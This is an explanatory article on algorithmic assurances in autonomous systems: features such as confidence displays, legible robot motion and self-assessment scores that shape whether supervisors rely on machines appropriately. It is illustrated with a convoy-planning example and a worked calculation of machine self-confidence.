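# Algorithmic Assurances and Human Trust in Autonomous Systems

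## What is an algorithmic assurance?

An algorithmic assurance is a feature that designers build into an autonomous system and that raises or lowers a user's trust in it. For example, a diagnostic program may print a probability beside its diagnosis, a delivery robot may slow down near people, and a coding agent may report that all the tests passed. People can use these features to decide whether to accept the system's work, check it or take over. An autonomous system here means any machine or program that pursues a goal someone has delegated to it and chooses at least some of its own actions, so the category includes robots, vehicles, decision aids and AI agents.

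People rely on automation both too much and too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated machinery, Lee and See treat both cases as the same kind of failure, in which people's use of the machine did not match its capabilities.

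### Where the term comes from

The fullest account of assurances is *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a 2019 survey by Israelsen and Ahmed of the University of Colorado Boulder. The title comes from a line spoken by HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has killed the rest of the crew, and the astronaut Dave Bowman is on his way to shut it down. HAL admits that things have not been "quite right" and promises, "very confidently", that they will be again.

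Israelsen and Ahmed define an assurance as a property or behaviour of an artificial agent that can increase or decrease user trust. They define an agent just as broadly, as anything that acts on a goal and has at least one capability from a list that includes perceiving, planning and learning. A simple assembly-line robot and HAL both qualify. They hope that techniques designed for simple machines will carry over to advanced ones.

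They trace the word, tentatively, to a 1983 workshop in Florida, where nine experts discussed supervisory control, the arrangement in which a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and steps in when necessary. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), uses "assurance" to describe the operator's state of mind. Operators who lack assurance that the machine will carry out their commands may spend a lot of time checking it, or bypass it altogether. The report therefore anticipates the current idea more than the current term, because it recognizes that operators act on how trustworthy a machine seems rather than how trustworthy it is. They will still check and bypass a dependable machine if they can't see that it is dependable. Sheridan and Hennessy also noticed that operators judge a system's reports about itself as well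 as its performance, asking for instance whether they can trust the warning indicators, so users must also decide whether to believe any assurance they are given.

Twenty years later, Lee and See made a related point about displays. Operators often can't watch an automated process directly and learn most of what they know about it from a screen or panel, so their trust can only be as well founded as the display's content and format allow. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Meanwhile, online shopping researchers had been studying "trust cues" on websites, which are much the same thing in another setting.

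Lillard and colleagues formally defined assurances for autonomous systems. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, the first version of the survey, credits them with much of the foundation, then broadens their definition and places it in a more complete model of trust. Related terms are still unsettled. A systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) lists "appropriate trust", "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance" among its keywords.

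### The convoy example

Israelsen and Ahmed use one example throughout their survey. An unmanned ground vehicle leads a small convoy, with an important passenger, through a network of roads. The vehicle has to get out quickly without meeting a hostile pursuer in the same network. At each step it can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Its information about the pursuer comes from ground sensors that cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms.

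The vehicle's planner can treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step while the true state of the world stays hidden. It works roughly as follows:

- The planner keeps a probability for each place where the pursuer might be.
- Every sensor report, or absence of one, shifts those probabilities according to Bayes' rule.
- A utility function scores outcomes, with a high score for a quick escape and a low one for capture.
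- The planner then looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible set of probabilities, with the highest average score. It usually has to settle for an approximation.

Looking for the pursuer conflicts with running from it. One route may let the vehicle locate the pursuer before heading for the exit but take much longer, while another leads straight out without the vehicle knowing where the pursuer is. Even the best possible policy is best only on average, and it can still lose the convoy on a given night.

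A human supervisor watches from a distance. The supervisor doesn't know in detail how the planner works, but can question its choices, switch it between aggressive and conservative stances, give it information about the pursuer, and approve or reject its plans. Assurances here include a stated probability of escape, a warning that the sensors are returning unexpected data, and an explanation of why the vehicle turned left.

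Showing the supervisor all of the machine's reasoning would defeat the machine's purpose, which is to take a hard piece of reasoning off someone's hands. Israelsen and Ahmed argue that autonomy is a form of delegation, and that someone who delegates a task mainly needs to know whether the subordinate can do it as intended, and has much less need to know how. This seems right, but it assumes that the supervisor can tell whether the machine will do the task as intended without examining how it works, which is not obvious for a planner built on approximations.

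### The trust cycle

Assurances act within a loop that Israelsen and Ahmed call the trust cycle. Suppose the vehicle proposes the northern road and displays an 80% chance of escape. The display makes a wary supervisor more willing to depend on the planner, and this added trust leads them to approve the plan instead of steering the convoy themselves. The vehicle then drives the northern road autonomously while the supervisor watches, and both its performance and the next display affect the supervisor's trust again.

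Lee and See explain that the loop can reinforce itself. People don't use a system they don't trust, so they have little chance to learn what it can do. They monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Small initial differences in trust can therefore lead one operator to leave everything to the machine and another to do everything by hand.

The strength of this effect depends on what the machine does. If a system highlights possible targets, a user can ignore its suggestions and still see whether they were right. But a user can't see how well a controller runs a pump until someone lets it run the pump. Assurances probably matter most for machines like the controller, because they are the only evidence a cautious user will get before taking the risk.

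An assurance influences behaviour only through trust and cannot force a person to do anything. Israelsen insists on this because the person is supposed to work with the machine, not be its puppet. If a designer removed the supervisor's "reject" button, more plans would go through, but removing the button would not be an assurance.

### Trust, reliance and the beliefs behind them

Israelsen and Ahmed define trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another party, and becomes vulnerable to it, after considering what that party is like. Lee and See describe it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Both definitions require that the person trusting has something at stake. Neither settles whether a machine can be trusted in the full moral sense, as one trusts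 a friend to keep a promise.

Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's advice, leaving it in control, or not checking its work. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance. A supervisor may trust the planner but have no time to set it up, or distrust it but approve its plan because three other convoys need attention. Self-confidence also matters, since people who rate their own skill highly and the machine's poorly tend to keep control.

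Trust can therefore change without a matching change in reliance. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust but not their use of the system. They conclude that designers should calibrate behaviour rather than trust, which nobody can measure directly. Lee and See do speak of calibrating trust, but their stated aim is appropriate reliance, and Israelsen accepts that designers can influence behaviour only through trust, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Still, a questionnaire on which users report more trust doesn't show that an assurance has worked. The better standard is appropriate reliance, which means relying on the system only when that gives the better expected result. In the convoy example, the supervisor should accept the plan if it offers a better prospect than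 the best available alternative.

Much of what makes up a person's trust lies beyond a designer's reach. Israelsen and Ahmed take their model from McKnight and Chervany, who combined research on trust from several disciplines, and it includes a general disposition to trust that develops from childhood and a belief that suitable regulations are in place. Out of this model the survey concentrates on three beliefs that assurances can plausibly change:

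- **Competence:** the system is able to do the task. The supervisor believes that the planner can find a way out.
- **Predictability:** the user can foresee what the system will do. The supervisor expects the vehicle to avoid a road where a sensor has just been triggered, and it does.
- **Situational normality:** conditions are ordinary. The sensors are working as usual and the pursuer isn't doing anything the planner's designers never considered.

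These beliefs can vary independently. A planner that takes clever detours may be competent and still confuse the person watching it. A supervisor may be right about the planner's competence on normal nights but wrong about tonight if someone has tampered with the sensors. A display that reports only past successes would support the supervisor's belief in the planner's competence without revealing the tampering.

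### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The survey describes failures of reliance using three terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced in 1997 for automation in general. Misuse is over-reliance, as when the supervisor approves plan after plan while the sensors are failing. Disuse is under-use, as when the supervisor switches to remote driving at the first odd turn. Abuse is deploying a system where it doesn't belong; Israelsen gives the example of using a quadcopter underwater. Misuse and disuse are behaviours, and they often stem from the corresponding errors of attitude, overtrust and undertrust.

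False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a system with a low error rate can produce many of them when real threats are rare. If a warning system catches every real threat and goes off wrongly in only 1% of quiet hours, but only one hour in a thousand brings a real threat, it will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. Users who learn to ignore the system are responding to that experience.

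Israelsen and Ahmed want assurances to steer users away from misuse, disuse and abuse. It is harder to see how they would prevent abuse, because the person who decides where to deploy a system is often a manager or a commander, who may never look at the display. A warning that the roads are unlike any the route planner was designed for is of limited use to a supervisor whose convoy has already set off. It would have to reach, before departure, whoever was planning the mission.

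### Hard assurances

Engineers who verify and certify systems use the word "assurance" for structured evidence that a system meets its specification, such as a proof or a certified test. Israelsen and Ahmed call these "hard assurances" and use "soft assurances" for those meant to affect a user's trust and behaviour. Hard assurances help a certifying body decide whether a system may enter service. Soft assurances are for the user, who usually receives them later, when deciding what to do with the system.

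Hard assurances aren't good enough for many autonomous systems, so users may need other kinds as well. A panel at a 2020 workshop on assured autonomy concluded that current certification practice applies poorly to the methods behind such systems, according to a summary in notes by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues (2020). The panel's example was code coverage, which the aviation software standard DO-178C uses to measure how much of a program's code the tests have run. In ordinary software, different inputs cause different parts of the code to run, so high coverage means that the tests have exercised many of the things the program can do. But a neural network puts every input through much the same arithmetic, so a single test case can satisfy the coverage metric and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle other inputs.

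Even a flawless certificate covers only the conditions in the specification, so the supervisor still has to know whether tonight's conditions are among them. The two kinds of assurance can overlap. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a method by Raman and colleagues that lets non-experts give a robot its task in structured everyday language. If the instructions are consistent and achievable, the software constructs a controller that provably follows them. If they aren't, it identifies which instructions cause the problem, so formal verification gives an ordinary user something to act on.

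### Effect and soundness

The survey defines an assurance by its effect. Something is an assurance if it can raise or lower a person's trust, whether or not it is true. If the vehicle's software displayed a 95% chance of escape on every mission, regardless of the roads and sensors, and supervisors believed it, that number would be an assurance. HAL's promise would also count, even though Dave disconnects the computer.

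The survey's abstract defines assurances more narrowly, as components "expressly designed to calibrate user trust". This would rule out a deliberate lie but not an honest mistake, since a designer who wants to calibrate trust but has a poor model of the pursuer will still produce an overconfident number. Safety engineers often add the missing requirement by defining assurance as grounds for *justified* confidence in a claim.

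The causal definition is still worth keeping because it lets researchers study misleading and honest signals with the same methods. It also includes implicit assurances, which are features that affect trust although nobody designed them to. In the survey's preprint, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) give the example of a robot whose old tyres make it look unsafe, which could cancel out the effect of a carefully designed display. The drawback is that researchers must test on users whether something is an assurance, and the preprint leaves open whether anyone can show that a specific assurance causes a specific behaviour.

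Under a causal definition, an assurance can also work perfectly and still do harm. Suppose the supervisor could bring the convoy out by a route of their own with a 60% chance of success. The planner's route has a true chance of 70%, the display reads 95%, and the supervisor accepts the plan. Accepting is the right decision, even though the displayed number is wrong. The next night, sensor interference cuts the plan's true chance to 40%. The display still reads 95%, the supervisor accepts again, and the convoy's chance of escape is 20 percentage points lower than on the supervisor's own route. The assurance is equally persuasive on both nights, so researchers who recorded only how much supervisors trusted the display, or how often they accepted its plans, would find no difference between the nights. They would need to compare the displayed chances with what happened to the convoys.

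## What kinds of assurance can designers build?

Israelsen and Ahmed sort assurances by how much of the machine's ordinary work depends on them. In their terms, the convoy vehicle's careful driving is an integral assurance, because the vehicle would drive worse without the part of the planner that slows it down near danger. The speed reading on the supervisor's screen is a supplemental assurance, because removing it would not change how the vehicle drives. Seven classes lie along the continuum between these extremes. Designers must plan an integral assurance from the beginning, but they can add a display to a finished machine.

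### Value alignment

At the integral end, the machine's conduct is itself the assurance. People tend to trust a machine that does what they would have wanted, so the designer tries to make the machine's utility function agree with the user's preferences. Israelsen and Ahmed write the ideal as a condition on the best action, a*, in a situation s:

> a* = arg max U_A(a, s) = arg max U_H(a, s)

Here U_A is the machine's utility function, U_H is the user's, and "arg max" picks out the action with the highest score. The two functions must put the same action first in every situation, though their scores can differ. This makes the condition hard to check, because a vehicle that takes the supervisor's preferred road on fifty nights may still have a utility function that favours something else on the fifty-first.

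Designers can estimate the user's utility function and then optimize it, or learn directly which actions would serve the user best. Either way, the machine must handle situations that nobody anticipated during training. The survey describes work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that treats the goals a designer writes down as noisy evidence of what the designer wants, which leaves the machine uncertain in unfamiliar settings. The survey's convoy example uses safe reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error while avoiding irreversible mistakes. A supervisor who remembers older vehicles taking risks notices that the new one is more cautious on dangerous stretches of road.

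Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether alignment earns trust. Their participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site a program recommended whether to send in an armoured robot for protection, which took about 15 seconds, or to enter directly and risk losing health. The right advice therefore depended on how heavily a participant weighed health against time. A fixed version of the program advised everyone by the same weights, while an adaptive version inferred each participant's weights from their choices and adopted them. (A third version inferred the weights but went on advising by its own, and did little better than the fixed one.)

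The 24 students trusted the adaptive version more, rating it 0.65 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for the fixed version. They followed about 36 of 40 recommendations from the adaptive version and 28 from the fixed one. But team performance, scored by each participant's own priorities, did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that a drone's threat reports usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices with either version. The experiment shows that participants agreed more with the adaptive version, but not that they relied on it more wisely.

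The benefit also depends on how wrong the program's starting estimate of people's values is. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, adds an experiment with 30 students in which the program started from a good estimate of what such students care about. Trust was about the same for every version, but participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on the fixed one, perhaps because its small adjustments made it harder to predict.

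Aligning a machine's values with a person's can even reduce trust. In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, an artificial person judges each recommendation by its outcome. In one case, an extremely cautious person has an equally cautious adviser in a town where 30% of the sites hold a gunman. The adviser recommends armour almost everywhere, as the person's own values require, but at about 70% of the sites the armour only wastes time, so trust ends up low. Advisers with mismatched values lose trust mainly where threats are common, because reckless advice usually turns out fine where they are rare. Someone who sees only the results can therefore distrust a machine that acts correctly on average, or trust one that does not.

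### Interpretable models

Designers can also let the user see how the machine decides, if the underlying model is simple enough to read. One such model is a decision tree, a chart of questions whose answers lead to an action. In the survey's example, the supervisor sees the vehicle make an unexpected turn and looks up the conditions that led to it. The tree shows that the vehicle was not equipped to make the turn the supervisor would have preferred.

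Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish building an interpretable model from explaining a complicated one after the fact, because such an explanation may not describe how the decision was made. Interpretable models don't have to be less accurate than opaque ones, but they take a lot of work to build, and a model built for one task seldom transfers to another. Users may also misread the model or understand only part of it.

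*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with 3,800 participants that revealed a less obvious danger. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a simple statistical model. Some of those with the model saw how it worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of the apartment or all eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions made the same predictions. Before the test, everyone with a model saw its predictions for ten apartments alongside the true prices.

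People who could see the inner workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model did, even though participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's figure. Participants then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it counted the bathrooms without considering the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the bathroom coefficient corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

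Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, with people too busy with the coefficients to notice that the apartment was odd. When a later experiment added a line of text flagging it as unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. Of the three beliefs that assurances can target, the clear model helped with predictability, but people needed help judging whether conditions were normal. A convoy supervisor absorbed in a decision tree could miss a strange sensor reading in the same way.

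Some of the survey's examples in this class are now outdated. The survey describes work by Mikolov and colleagues, who gave each word a fixed position in a mathematical space. Adding "German" to "airlines" led to entries such as "Lufthansa", so a person could check the result by eye. Language models built on the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, have replaced these fixed positions. They compute a new representation of each word from the surrounding text, over many layers, and nobody can read the result as they would a decision tree.

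### Human-like behaviour

Designers can give robots cues that people already read in one another. A robot may lean before it turns, glance where it is heading or back away from something unfamiliar. In the convoy example, the supervisor expects the vehicle to take one road. The vehicle moves briefly towards that road before taking another, and the supervisor gathers that it would have gone the expected way if it could.

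The best-developed technique is legible motion, which Dragan and colleagues formalized in 2013. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define it alongside predictable motion, and the two definitions run in opposite directions:

- **Predictability** depends on the probability of the motion given the goal. The observer knows what the robot is trying to do, and the question is whether it moves as expected.
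- **Legibility** depends on the probability of the goal given the motion so far. The observer doesn't know the goal and has to work it out. The score averages this probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments.

When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side, a straight path is predictable, but an observer can't tell until late which cup the arm is reaching for. If the arm swings wide to the left, the observer can soon tell that it is reaching for the left cup, although few people would have expected that path.

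*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. Normally the user can't see what the robot has inferred, so they keep steering even when the inference is correct. In the legible version, the robot gives each possible movement two scores. The first measures progress towards the inferred object. The second compares how likely the movement would be if the user wanted that object with how likely it would be if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. The robot then picks the movement with the best weighted sum.

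In a simulation with 20 participants and two objects close together, people correctly named the object the robot had inferred in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, and in 96% with moderate legibility. Some participants found the strongest legibility setting too assertive. Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their control input by 27%, but the task took 12% longer because the arm no longer took the shortest path.

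People handed over more of the work, but Liu and colleagues did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Their system gives the robot more control as its confidence rises and the object gets closer. They warn that a mistaken inference could become both more noticeable and harder for the user to ignore. Noticing the mistake sooner would help only if the user could still overrule the robot.

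Lights, speech and text can also convey a robot's next action, and in one study they did so better than motion. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, viewers answered correctly about 14% of the time. Body movements such as leaning and crouching raised this to 44%, indicator lights to 58%, a spoken announcement to 82% and a written one to 88%. Adding a second, matching signal to lights, speech or text did not improve accuracy further.

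Viewers' confidence did not rise with their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, people who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7, although most of their answers were wrong. Those who saw body movements were right three times as often but rated their confidence at only 4.2. Differences in trust between the signals were not statistically significant. If an assurance has to change trust, this study does not show that any of the signals was one, even though people learned a good deal from them about what the robot would do.

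The videos probably favoured text and speech, because Cohen and colleagues enlarged the robot's display so that viewers could see it and had not optimized its movements for legibility. On a real pavement, a written message fails if the pedestrian is behind the robot or can't read the language, and noise may drown out a spoken one. Pagliarani and colleagues think robots should communicate mainly through motion, and use lights and words to clarify what remains ambiguous. That seems sensible for a robot passing strangers, but less sensible for one whose supervisor is looking at a screen.

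Early systems produced legible motion using cost functions that engineers tuned by hand. Since the survey, researchers have also trained systems on data to move legibly, in some cases with diffusion models, which can generate paths ranging from ambiguous to unmistakable. Human likeness also carries a wider risk, because a natural voice or moving "eyes" that see nothing may suggest abilities the machine lacks.

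### User interaction

A machine can make up for its weaknesses by getting help from its human supervisor. The supervisor may act as an extra planner, or as an extra sensor whose reports the machine combines with its own data. Israelsen and Ahmed expect this to produce well-founded trust, because people who work alongside a machine see for themselves what it can do. In the convoy example, the vehicle requests information about the pursuer, and the supervisor passes on a sighting from another source.

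The survey cites a study in which Tellex and colleagues built an assembly robot that compares events with what its internal models predict. When the two don't match, the robot asks a person for help. A user who knows this can leave the robot alone, expecting it to ask for help if something goes wrong.

This makes the robot's silence an assurance, but one that is only as reliable as the robot's ability to detect its own failures. If its models miss a failure, it won't ask for help, and the user will probably assume all is well. Frequent requests also interrupt the person the machine was supposed to relieve. To limit these interruptions, Kaupp and Makarenko had a navigating robot ask only when the expected value of the answer was high enough, and they set the threshold through trials with people before deployment. A supervisor can also be wrong, and a mistaken sighting would shift the convoy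 planner's probabilities just as a false alarm from a sensor does.

### Self-assessment

A machine can estimate how well it is likely to do a particular task and report the result. This usually requires no change to how it performs the task, so this class of assurance lies closer to the supplemental end. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used an image classifier's mistakes on its training images to predict where it would go wrong on new ones, so that it would not fail without warning. In the convoy example, the vehicle compares tonight's road network with earlier ones before departure and reports high confidence that its planning software will find a good route.

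That report covers the planning software but not the sensors, so the supervisor could easily read too much into it. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) addresses this by scoring different parts of a planner's decision-making separately. Israelsen and Ahmed also place after-the-fact explanations in this class.

They appear to have swapped the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, describing the first as uncertainty about the input and the second as uncertainty about the model. Epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty that comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and more examples of the same kind won't remove it. A supervisor should respond to them differently. If the convoy planner's uncertainty is high because it wasn't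 trained on road networks like this one, the supervisor may know better and should consider taking over. If the uncertainty comes from random false alarms in the ground sensors, the supervisor has the same poor information and may do no better by hand.

### Information visualization

Designers can have a machine show its results visually. For example, Chadalavada and colleagues had a robot project its planned path onto the floor so that people nearby could see where it was about to go.

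For a remote supervisor, the survey's main example is the trust annunciator panel, which Hutchins and colleagues proposed in 2015. Its indicators show the level of uncertainty in the sensors and in the planning algorithm, along with the effect of that uncertainty on output quality and its likely impact on the mission. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) traces the panel to early work on machine self-confidence, a machine's belief in its own ability to meet a mission's goals. The convoy supervisor would see, for instance, that sensor readings are somewhat uncertain in tonight's weather but that this should have little effect on the escape.

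An untrained operator would struggle to work out that relationship alone. Hutchins and colleagues used expert knowledge to draw it, so the panel can show only problems the experts foresaw. If none of them thought of sabotage, the panel has no indicator for it, and reassuring readings may then be worse than no readings.

A display can also show how a system's confidence changes over time. A presentation published by the US National Defense Industrial Association describes a "confidence trend display" by McGuirl and Sarter that plots a system's current confidence together with its recent history. It reports that this display improved trust calibration compared with more limited ones. A supervisor who sees only "70%" can't tell whether confidence has been steady or has just fallen from 95%.

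### Leaving the user to judge

At the supplemental end, the machine does little or nothing to interpret its data, and the user draws conclusions from raw readings or from watching it work. In the convoy example, the supervisor sees a high speed on the speedometer, but the vehicle's position on the map isn't changing. The supervisor remembers from training that this usually means the wheels are spinning or the vehicle is stuck on a ridge, and sends help.

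This is cheap to build at any stage, which makes it tempting. Israelsen and Ahmed point out that it rests on four strong assumptions:

1. Users can form a good enough mental model of the machine on their own to use it properly.
2. Different users have similar enough abilities and experience to draw the right conclusions.
3. No other compelling source of information confuses the picture.
4. Common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events, don't interfere over the long run.

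The assumptions are most plausible for trained crews and fail for products sold to the general public. They can hold well enough that people base their reliance on a system's performance. In an experiment by Desai and colleagues, people worked with a robot to search a building for victims and could switch it between manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous control. When the researchers changed the robot's reliability, participants changed how long they left it in each mode.

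Supervisors learn much less about rare failures from experience. If a vehicle fails on one mission in a hundred, a supervisor who watches fifty missions has about a 60% chance of never seeing a failure. A supervisor who saw none would be too confident in the vehicle, even though that confidence matched what they had seen.

### Combining and adapting assurances

Across these classes, the survey also distinguishes component assurances from composite ones. A component assurance describes a single capability of the machine, such as how confident it is in one classification. A composite assurance merges several of these into one signal. The survey's example is a self-confidence score by Aitken, which combines five measures into a number from −1 to 1 so that a novice can understand it at a glance. When the survey appeared, only two of the five measures had been quantified.

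A single score can hide a serious weakness. If the score were a plain average, and the planner rated itself at 0.9 on four measures and at −0.6 on how well its model fits tonight's conditions, the display would read 0.6. The supervisor might reasonably send the convoy out with a planner whose model no longer applied. Reporting the lowest of the five ratings would avoid this, but would also raise alarms over trivial weaknesses. Israelsen and Ahmed leave open how designers should combine the parts, and whether the effect of a composite on the user equals the sum of its components' effects.

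The other distinction is between telling and tutoring. A telling assurance is the same for everyone, while a tutoring assurance adapts to the user's experience and helps them learn over time when to trust the machine. Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research on tutoring people this way. Okamura and Yamada came closer in 2020 with cues that appear only when a user's trust seems to need correcting. According to NDIA's presentation, every kind of cue they tried improved trust calibration compared with no cue.

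Cues like these respond to a user's current behavior rather than follow a planned series of lessons. They also depend on an accurate estimate of how much trust the system deserves, which the system needs in order to judge whether a user trusts it too much. If that estimate is too high, the system will encourage careful users to rely on it more.

### Do built-in assurances work better?

Israelsen and Ahmed say that designers generally build integral assurances to come as close as possible to guaranteeing certain effects on trust and behaviour, while supplemental assurances are typically weaker and only encourage good use. They cite no experiment that compares the two classes, but some later experiments designed for other purposes bear on the claim.

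*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes an experiment in which 327 people used a classifier to help them judge whether tweets were offensive. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It either gave no explanation, highlighted the words that had driven its decision, or highlighted words at random. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. Faithful explanations did not persuade people to trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong, and explanations of either kind lowered trust in the one that was nearly always right.

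But this result also shows that the continuum is a poor guide to what will convince a person, because it ranks assurances by how integral they are to the machine. Few things are more integral to a classifier than accuracy, yet participants learned about it by watching the classifier's answers, and the survey puts watching a machine perform in its last and most supplemental class.

Other results go against the claim more directly. In the comparison by Cohen and colleagues, people learned far more from words on a screen than from the movement of the robot's own body. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw only the model's predictions, and so had to judge it by performance, caught its large mistake more often than those who could also inspect the model. Adding a line of text then removed most of the second group's disadvantage. The adaptive program of Bhat and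 colleagues, the purest case of an integral assurance among these, raised trust and agreement without significantly improving performance.

These studies used different tasks and mostly measured different things, so they don't show which class is best. They give designers little reason to expect that building in an assurance will by itself lead people to rely on the system appropriately. Integral assurances seem useful mainly because they can improve the outcome even if nobody notices them. A vehicle that slows down near danger protects its passenger while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, whereas a warning light helps only if someone sees it. But a supervisor who mistakes the slowing for excessive caution may still switch to remote driving and lose that protection.

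## How can a machine estimate its own chance of success?

Most of these assurances depend on an estimate of how well the machine is likely to do. A machine that plans ahead already has much of what it needs to make one. It can simulate the task many times before starting and report how the attempts turned out.

Ahmed's group at Colorado has been developing this idea since 2016 under the name Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. The framework computes confidence from statistics the planner already produces, whereas the trust annunciator panel relied on experts to work out in advance how confident a machine should be. Confidence is always measured against a standard that a person has set. For example, a truck that usually takes twenty minutes is competent for a customer who will wait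 half an hour, but not for one who will wait ten minutes.

### The planner's model of the task

The framework mainly concerns planners that treat their task as a Markov decision process. This is a simpler version of the convoy planner's model, in which the planner can observe the current state of the world and doesn't have to infer it. It has four parts:

- a set of states, such as the possible positions of the vehicle and its pursuer
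- a set of actions, such as turning left or staying put
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action (it depends only on the current state, not on how the world got there, which is what "Markov" means)
- a reward, positive or negative, for each step

Israelsen and colleagues replace the convoy with a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. Reaching the destination earns 1,000 points, capture costs 1,000 and every other step on the road costs 100. The solver, the program that makes the plan, looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It usually counts later rewards for less, so the total is

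> U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1.

The solver can find the best policy for a small road network by working through every state. This takes too long on a large network, so solvers use approximations such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the current state. The resulting plan is approximate, and the model used to make it leaves things out. Gautam and colleagues address this by monitoring a robot for departures from its designers' assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a sophisticated planner may rest on so many assumptions that checking them all would take more computing than the planning itself. They instead measure how far the plan's outcome is likely to exceed or fall short of the user's standard.

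### Five scores

The framework is "factorized" because it grades several parts of the decision process separately:

- **Outcome assessment:** how far the likely results of the plan exceed or miss the user's standard.
- **Solver quality:** how the plan compares with one from a better solver.
- **Model quality:** how well the model's predictions match what the machine observes.
- **Alignment with the user's intent:** how accurately the machine has turned the user's wishes into rewards and constraints.
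- **Past experience:** how the machine has done on similar tasks.

A change in the task can change one score without affecting another. If the customer adds a stop far from the destination, the outcome assessment score falls, even though the solver is as good as before. If the truck has done badly on the same roads before, its past-experience score should be low even when tonight's simulations look fine.

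Only some of the five factors exist as working software. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* reports that by 2022 the group had studied outcome assessment and solver quality, assuming the other three were ideal. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) added a measure of model quality in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*. Alignment and past experience remain largely proposals. This order of work is understandable, since a planner can compute its likely outcomes from its own simulations but can't use them to check whether its goal matches what the user intended. As a result, outcome assessment is the best-developed score but also relies on the most assumptions.

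### From simulated runs to a label

Outcome assessment starts from an outcome the user cares about and a threshold for it. Suppose a robot has to cross a room within 60 seconds. Before setting off, it simulates the drive ten times and gets times of 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 58, 65 and 80 seconds.

The method then adds up the margins on each side of the limit. Eight runs finish early, by 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 2 seconds, for a total of 82 seconds. Two finish late, by 5 and 20 seconds, for a total of 25. Dividing each total by all ten runs gives an upper partial moment (UPM) of 8.2 seconds and a lower partial moment (LPM) of 2.5 seconds, which are the average gain and average shortfall per run. Financial analysts use the ratio of the two to judge investments, because an ordinary average would let gains and losses cancel out.

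The ratio here is 3.28, but it has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to display. Israelsen and colleagues pass its logarithm through an S-shaped curve, and at the standard setting the result simplifies to

> score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM) = (8.2 − 2.5) / (8.2 + 2.5) = 0.53

This score runs from −1, when every run is over the time limit, to 1, when every run is under it. Conlon and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, on which the score becomes UPM / (UPM + LPM), or 82/107, which is 0.77. Their labels are "very bad" below 0.25, "bad" up to 0.4, "fair" up to 0.6, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that, so the robot reports "very good" confidence. If the slowest run had taken 85 seconds instead of 80, the score would be 82/112, or 0.73, and the robot would report only "good" confidence.

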